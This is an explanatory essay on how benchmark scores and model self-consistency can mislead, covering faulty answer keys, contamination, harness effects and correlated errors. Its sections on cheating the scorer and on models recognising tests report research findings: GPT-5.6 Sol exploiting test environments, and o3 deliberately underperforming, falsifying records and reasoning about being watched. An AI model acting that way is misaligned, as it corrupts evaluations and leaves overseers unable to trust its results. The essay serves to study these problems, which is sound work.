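If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 answer keys are wrong, a model that scores 94% must have matched at least 40 of the wrong keys, even if it answered the other 900 questions correctly. If it answered only 95% of those 900 correctly, it must have matched 85 of the wrong keys.

That many matches would suggest that the model had memorised the key, or that it shares errors with the people who wrote it, perhaps because both relied on the same mistaken source. Either way, the extra points are not evidence of ability. This reasoning holds only if each of the 100 questions has one right answer and the key gives a different one. If a question is ambiguous, a model can match the key by reading the question as the key's writers did.

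### Tests that reject correct programs

Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three experts vetted each problem. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limitations in the models explained the remaining failures.

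OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct program that gives the function another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

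Those 82 problems are 16% of the 500. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score 84%, so the best models were already near the ceiling. The true ceiling may have been lower, since nobody audited the other 362 problems. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 tended to fail, the audit was much better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to developers but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks and two groups then reviewed them separately. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five per task, judged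 249 broken (34.1%).

Here the best pass rate, 80.3%, is higher than the ceiling the engineers' figures imply. For 9.4% of the tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient, which doesn't lower the ceiling. That leaves about 25% of tasks on which a correct program might fail, and so a ceiling of about 75%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks that should have been very hard to pass, amounting to at least 5% of the total. They may have remembered the original code or guessed unstated requirements from the rest of the project, or the engineers may have been too quick to call a task broken. The agents were more cautious, but their figures still put the ceiling at only about 77%.

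### Questions seen in training

Public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. To look for it in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three recalled parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the official fix, including line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them to the other models, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The test shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it didn't measure how much this raised their scores.

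Better evidence about scores comes from tasks that a model shouldn't have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software project the task was about, had added a parameter by that name around version 4.1.

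Gema and colleagues found a similar sign in MMLU. On professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suggest memorisation as the cause, which is plausible for formal logic, where many keys are wrong. The law results have a simpler explanation. Many of the questions assume American law without saying so, and a model that makes the same assumption will agree with the key.

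Keeping a benchmark's questions private helps less when a model's developer can see them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. Scores for OpenAI's models therefore need more caution than scores for models whose developers have never seen the problems.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that presents a task to a model, carries information from one step to the next and records the result. Its effect can be larger than the difference between two models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for one model under two harnesses. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, also varied a setting that controls how much the model reasons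 before it acts. Some of the results were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort than with the Standard harness at the highest effort. OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

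The two harnesses measure different things, so neither gives Astra's true score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. Many press reports mistakenly mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

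Ordinary details of the test setup matter too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own computers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* checked its setup by reproducing the results OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4. If a model answers the anchor questions with one harness and the unchecked questions with another, its accuracy on the anchor questions may be weak evidence of its accuracy on the unchecked ones.

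### Cheating on the scorer

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

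| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The first row follows METR's standard method. It may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. The last row is too high if it is meant to measure the model's ability to do the work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

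All three also depend on METR having noticed the cheating. A successful exploit counts as an ordinary success if it goes undetected, so someone has to check how the model got the result as well as the result itself. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

### Models that recognise a test

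In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that the model o3 sometimes remarked in its reasoning that it seemed to be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These remarks influenced how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced the remarks to a stage of training aimed at improving the model's abilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 made such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share in ability tests stayed at zero.

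This finding is fairly reassuring for anchors made of factual questions but worrying for tests of honesty. It covers only what the model wrote. A broader category, reasoning about how a task is graded or who might be watching, increased in both kinds of test.

A model may also have a reason to fail a knowledge test. In one scenario, the model learned that a high score would prevent its release. The finished version of o3 took a misaligned action, such as deliberately underperforming, in 10.8% of runs, compared with 1.7% before the last stages of training. Such a model's score would depend on its willingness to answer correctly as well as on its knowledge.

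Training can make the problem harder to see. Another scenario tested whether o3 would falsify records. Between the same two versions, the share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing the reasoning down.

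### Honesty tests that measure knowledge

A benchmark can avoid all these faults and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences and warns that claims are poorly supported when a task is only weakly linked to the quality it is meant to measure. It also offers a checklist for benchmark developers.

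The standard example for honesty is TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark that tests how often models produce plausible-sounding misinformation, such as popular misconceptions. At first, larger models did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Ren and colleagues point out that the trend later reversed and the largest models now do better. Changes in knowledge explain this pattern more simply than changes in honesty. Larger models may have first picked up more of the common mistakes, and still larger ones may have learned enough to correct them.

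TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, so it can't distinguish a model that believes a misconception from one that knows better and repeats it. It also can't detect a well-informed model that answers these questions correctly but lies when it has an incentive to. Developers have nevertheless presented such results as evidence of honesty. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models give accurate and factual information. Their benchmark, MASK, separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise.

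Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Two tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different qualities should give different results (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. If an honesty test ranks models in nearly the same order as a general knowledge test, the evaluator should suspect that the honesty test measures knowledge, though better-informed models could also happen to be more honest.

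### What an anchor must have

A benchmark first needs verified answer keys. Several people should check each answer against a source, ideally without seeing the original key, and recheck any question on which a strong model disagrees with the key. They should also recheck a random sample of the questions on which every model agrees with the key, because Vendrow and colleagues' method would miss errors there. For programming tasks, they also need to check that the tests accept correct solutions that differ from the official one and reject incomplete solutions.

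For a benchmark to work as an anchor, the model must not have seen the questions in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a factual benchmark of 2,104 questions with answers confirmed by people, and keeps half of the questions private. Another option is to choose a model whose training data is known. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected MMLU questions as an anchor for repeated answers, and includes IBM's Granite models, whose developers had tried to keep benchmarks out of the training data. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that contamination is more likely in larger models, which learn from more text.

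The hardest requirement to meet is that the anchor's questions resemble those the claim is about. The FACTS questions reflect what users want to know, which makes them a better anchor for a general assistant than examination questions would be. But the benchmark includes only questions that were difficult for a group of open models and whose answers appear in Wikipedia. A model's accuracy on them may be lower than its accuracy on typical factual questions, and doesn't show how it would do on questions whose answers aren't in any encyclopedia. The questions also have to match in difficulty, and separate experiments are needed to test whether results on easy questions carry over to hard ones.

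For a claim about an untested drug, the best anchor would probably be a set of similar drugs whose trial results came out after the model's training data ends. The evaluator would know the results, the model couldn't have memorised them, and the questions would resemble the one about the untested drug. There might be few such trials, though, which would make the estimate of the model's accuracy imprecise. If the model were right about 35 of 50 drugs, its accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%.

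## Asking the same question many times: what repeated answers reveal

An anchor shows how accurate a model is on questions like the ones that matter, but it doesn't show which of the model's unchecked answers to trust. The usual way to decide is to ask each question many times and see how often the model gives the same answer. Researchers first did this in 2022 to make answers more accurate, and soon began using it to detect errors. More recent evidence shows that it detects some errors well and others not at all.

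### From voting to entropy

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method that samples several answers to a problem from a model, each with its own written reasoning, and keeps the most common final answer. This helps with calculations because mistakes can produce many different numbers, while correct reasoning always leads to the same one. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over twelve wrong numbers. Each wrong number then appears only 5% of the time, so the most common answer among 50 samples will almost always be the right one.

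Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 50 samples is right only about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for a small Qwen model and on 66% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 70 points.

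SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses repeated samples to flag false statements. It collects several more responses to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original by how well the others agree with it. SelfCheckGPT needs only the text of the responses, so it works on commercial models whose internal probabilities aren't available. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the assumption behind such methods, which is that a model's sampled answers should be similar if it has learned a fact, and should diverge and contradict one another if it hasn't.

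Two answers can have different wording and the same meaning, though. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The software samples perhaps ten answers, and a second program compares them in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and the entropy is

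$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times which painkiller Bayer brought to market in 1899. The model answers "aspirin" six times, "acetylsalicylic acid" three times and "ibuprofen" once. If we treat the three wordings as different answers, the entropy is 0.90. If we count the two names for aspirin as one answer, the split becomes nine to one and the entropy falls to 0.33. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would give zero. The evaluator treats high entropy as a warning, but this check misses consistent errors, since a model that answered "ibuprofen" all ten times would also score zero.

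High entropy can also be a false alarm, because some questions have several right answers. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. The older model text-davinci-003 chose fairly consistently among the valid continuations, but it nearly always gave the other valid ones a higher probability than any wrong one.

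### Rewording the question

Zhang and colleagues tried to catch repeated errors by changing the question. In their example, a model was asked three times whether 3691 is prime. It is, but the model answered no each time, twice claiming that it is divisible by 7 and 13 and once that it is divisible by 7 and 19. When the question became "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", the model correctly answered yes. Their method, SAC3, uses a model to reword the question ten times, checks that the rewordings keep the original meaning, and counts how many of the new answers conflict with the original one. It can also put the questions to a second model.

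The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from GPT-3.5.

| Questions | Repeating the question | Rewording it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Was there ever a US senator from this state who attended this college? | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA (open-ended) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions (open-ended) | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The near-perfect scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. Every number in the prime set was prime, and the wrong answers, which Zhang and colleagues had made up, all read "No, it is not a prime number". A detector that flagged every "no" would have scored 1.00 without checking whether any number was prime. In the senator set, the correct answer was always no. If GPT-3.5 merely tended to say yes to reworded questions about primes and no to reworded questions about senators, the method would look excellent. The open-ended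 questions are a better test because people checked answers the model had actually given. On those questions, rewording raised the AUROC by about 7 points out of 100, a useful improvement that still leaves many errors undetected.

### Errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* reports that self-consistent errors made up a larger share of mistakes in larger models. The study covered nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), tested on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller models, or slightly more.

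Pinhanez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models the corrected MMLU questions ten times each. They called a model's answer to a question consistent if at least nine of the ten repeats matched. At a temperature of 0.3, the results for four of the models were:

| Model | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58% | 22% | 21% |
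| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 81% | 15% | 4% |

For the three larger models, between 88% and 97% of the wrong answers were consistent. An evaluator who flagged only the inconsistent answers would have missed nearly all the errors. Raising the temperature exposes more errors, but the effect varies by model. At a temperature of 1.0, the share of errors that were consistent fell from about 88% to 59% for Qwen 2.5 72B, but only from 97% to 94% for Mixtral.

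On SciQ with Llama 3.1 8B, the detector mentioned earlier, semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Across four models and both sets of questions, *Too Consistent to Detect* reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

Much of that drop follows from the definitions. Self-consistent errors are those where repeated samples all mean the same thing, and semantic entropy measures how much the meanings differ. Ten more samples from the same model at the same temperature will therefore usually have an entropy at or near zero. Correct answers sometimes vary, so the detector can easily rate them as more likely to be wrong than the self-consistent errors.

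More surprisingly, detectors that don't compare samples also got worse. For the same model and questions, a detector based on the average probability of the answer's tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and one that prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true fell from 0.76 to 0.63. The best single-model detector, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors seem hard to distinguish from knowledge even with access to that internal activity.

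A detector's overall score therefore depends on the mix of errors. If half of a model's errors were self-consistent, semantic entropy's AUROC over all errors would be about 0.67, halfway between its 0.46 on self-consistent errors and its 0.88 on the others. The score would be lower for a larger model that made the same number of self-consistent errors but fewer of the other kind.

### High agreement on hard questions

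Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each person asked each assigned question 50 times at temperature 1. Ding compared the agreement rate with whether the most common answer was right.

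His main measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across all combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, with values of 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The lower correlations on GPQA make sense, because its questions have only four options, so two wrong answers are much more likely to match by accident.

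| Model, on GPQA | Majority answer right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1, the largest and most consistent of the three models, was wrong on 48% of its high-agreement answers. Knowing that it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time would raise an evaluator's confidence in that answer by only 4 points, from 48% to 52%. For the smaller models, the same information would raise confidence by 10 to 14 points.

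Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. Ding took 48 GPQA questions and put the options in two new random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. The drops in accuracy are uncertain because there were so few questions, and the 95% intervals for mini's two scores (35 to 65% and 19 to 41%) overlap. Still, anyone who repeats a multiple-choice question should shuffle the options each time, so that a model's tendency to choose certain letters doesn't count as agreement.

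One weakness of the study is how its data were collected. The 53 people were students doing an assignment for a graduate course. They wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record the exact model version or the date. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version. GPT-4.1 again had a higher agreement rate than mini, 89% against 82%, although both were right on 48% of the questions. This supports the finding that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than mini but not more accurate. The 48% error rate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval of 40 to 56%. Some of the errors may also be faults in the answer key, which the answers consistently contradicted on at least one question.

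Agreement did help save money. When Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once the answers converged, it needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority answer was right just as often.

### Reasoning and the collision index

Many newer models are trained to reason at length before they answer, but Ding's main data includes none of them. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in training data and size. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. He tested an 8-billion-parameter version and a 32-billion-parameter version on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. The study has 74,944 samples, half from these on-and-off comparisons and half from four other models included for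 comparison.

To measure how concentrated the errors are, Althoubi estimated the collision probability for each problem. If $n$ samples are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, his collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)} .$$

The index is the share of pairs of wrong answers that match. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong: four are 12, one is 15 and one is 20. Six wrong answers form 15 pairs, and the four 12s form 6 matching pairs, so the index is 6/15, or 0.40. Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

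| Benchmark | Format | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open answer | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | Open answer | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | Open answer | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024. They aren't fully independent, because they involve only two sets of weights. Four of the ten differences are also too uncertain on their own to rule out zero. The pattern across all ten is better evidence than any single row.

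The index might also rise with reasoning because the model makes fewer errors, so its average covers fewer and harder problems, which may lead to the same mistake more often. Althoubi checked this by comparing the two modes only on problems where both gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems to use, and the index rose in the other nine. Reasoning therefore seems to concentrate errors in Qwen3, at least on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The study did not test the much larger reasoning models of 2026.

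Overall, voting was almost as useful with reasoning as without it, even though the remaining errors were more likely to match. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between a single sample's accuracy and 100%, both for reasoning models and for the others. Errors can win a vote only if there are enough of them. In Qwen3, averaged over the benchmarks and the two model sizes, fewer than half the samples were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. Matching errors could therefore change the result on far fewer problems.

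On GPQA, reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy from 51% to 63% and its collision index from 0.65 to 0.77. By the agreement formula, if all the questions were equally hard, two matching answers would be right 62% of the time without reasoning and 79% with it. If the errors had stayed as varied, the second figure would have been 82%. The more concentrated errors therefore lowered the figure by 3 points, while the higher accuracy raised it by about 20. The questions aren't equally hard, so the true percentages are probably lower, but the comparison explains why the harm from concentrated errors doesn't show up in a model's overall score.

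The remaining errors were somewhat harder to detect with reasoning on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, the agreement rate's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to the votes that looked most confident, but this did not beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

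### Where repetition works

Repeated sampling did much better in an audit of the small language model that Apple lets developers build into their apps. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) found that the model, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, stated an average confidence of 98.8% on factual questions. Its stated confidence didn't help identify wrong answers (AUROC 0.47). A classifier that used 15 features a user could see in an answer, such as its length and amount of hedging, had an AUROC of 0.55.

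They then compared signals on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Signal | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the model's reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the answer | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The signals that need only one answer add almost no computing, but none of them worked on both tasks. Agreement among repeated answers did, though it takes five times as much computing as a single answer, which matters on a battery-powered device.

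Pandey and colleagues built a filter that withholds an answer when the five samples disagree too much. On questions with a false premise, such as those about things that don't exist, it cut confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%. However, a filter that withheld every answer would have scored even better on that set, because the right response to each question is to decline or to challenge the premise. On 103 ordinary factual questions, the model gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones without the filter. The filter let through 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and withheld the other 74. Withholding that many might be acceptable in a medical app but would be very frustrating in a general assistant.

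Sampling probably works better here because small models repeat fewer of their errors. The same check would have missed most of the errors made by the larger models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested.

### When a second model is an independent witness

When a model keeps repeating its own mistake, asking a different model can help. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Adding a classifier that reads a second model's internal activity as it processes the first model's answer also improved detection. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, it raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

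Ding's comparison across companies is less encouraging. He asked three of Anthropic's Claude models GPQA questions, 46 of which could be compared with the GPT-4.1 results.

| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected from each model's own habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

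The last column accounts for the models' preferences for particular letters. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All these percentages are rough because each row has only 12 to 15 questions. All four models were marked wrong on six of the 46 questions. The key may be wrong on some of these, including one where it lists B and every model answered D.

The 9.6% and the 71% are shares of different things. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen repeated an error, including those that Llama got right, while the 71% leaves out questions that the second model got right. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly 24 of the 46 questions, so Haiku and Sonnet each repeated about 40% of its errors, and Opus about 25%. These shares are still well above 9.6%, probably in part because of the format. Two models that both miss a four-option question have only three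 wrong answers to choose from, while the quiz questions had open answers. The 9.6% also counts only errors that the second model made every time.

Larger comparisons suggest that shared errors are common on multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Across the questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't show which one.

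Choosing a second model from another company doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared dozens of models on one collection of benchmarks and hundreds on another. Two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so an evaluator who picks the best available second model may get one that makes the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applies the same concern to using one model to judge another's work.

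Evaluators therefore have to measure independence, which they can do with anchor questions, whose correct answers are known. They can count how often the second model gives the same answer as the first, separately for the questions the first model got right and those it got wrong. Dividing the match rate on right answers by the match rate on wrong ones gives the factor by which a match should multiply the odds that an answer is right. Suppose the second model matches 80% of the first model's right answers. If it repeats 10% of the errors, a match multiplies the odds by eight, which raises a 50% chance of being right to 89%. If it repeats 40% of the errors, the odds only double, and the chance rises to 67%.

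The results for GPT-4.1 and Claude were close to that second case. Haiku and Sonnet each gave the same answer as GPT-4.1 on at most 29 of the 46 questions, and 10 of each model's shared answers were wrong. So at least a third of the answers each Claude model shared with GPT-4.1 were wrong according to the answer key.

A second model is an independent check on the first if it repeats the first model's errors no more often than its own error rate and habits would predict. None of the evidence here shows two strong models meeting that standard on hard questions. A partly dependent model can still be useful if the evaluator knows how often it repeats the first model's errors and keeps the first model's answer out of its prompt. In the case of the untested drug, both models may well have learned about it from the same few early papers. If those papers were too optimistic, both models could say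 every time that the drug will work, and their agreement would give the evaluator no more evidence than one model's answer.

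## Asking logically related questions: tests for self-contradiction

Repeating a question can't expose an error that a model makes every time, but asking a different question about the same subject sometimes can. Suppose a model always puts Argentina's chance of winning the next football World Cup at 50%. Nobody can check that forecast before the tournament. But a team must get through the group stage to win, so the model should put Argentina's chance of getting through at 50% or higher. If it puts that chance at 40%, the two forecasts can't both be right.

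Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The evaluator looks for questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that stand in some relation $P$, chosen so that their true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ must stand in some relation $Q$:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

In the example, $P$ is that one event can't happen without the other, and $Q$ is that the first event's probability is no higher than the second's. The true answers satisfy $Q$, so if the model's answers violate it, at least one of them is wrong, though the evaluator can't tell which. The contradiction bound for reworded questions applies the same reasoning to questions that share one answer, and passing that test doesn't prove the answers are right either.

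### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tried the method in three areas where people can't easily check individual answers. They tested models available in 2023, so we can't use their violation rates to judge how often current models contradict themselves.

For chess, they used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. People can see whether Leela wins a game but can't reliably tell whether its score for a particular position is right. The scores run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the rules of chess imply that some positions should get the same score.

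| Positions that should get the same score | Number tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A position without pawns, and the same position rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
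| A position, and the same position with the two sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The rates in the top row are high partly because each position had seven rotated or reflected versions, and only the largest difference counted. Large differences were rare, but they can decide games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

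The number of violations evaluators find depends on how they look for them. When Leela searched more deeply before scoring, 0.05% of randomly generated positions without pawns produced differences above 0.5. A program that repeatedly altered positions to increase the differences found ones above 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5% of cases.

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events up to 2050. They counted a violation as strong when it exceeded a fixed threshold.

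| Check | What counts as a strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite miss a total of 1 by more than 0.2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | Two wordings of a question get probabilities more than 0.2 apart | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for five years, such as the number of people who will have climbed Everest, have a rank correlation below 0.6 with the order they should follow | 42.0% | 16.0% |
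| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)P(B)$ and $P(B \mid A)P(A)$ differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

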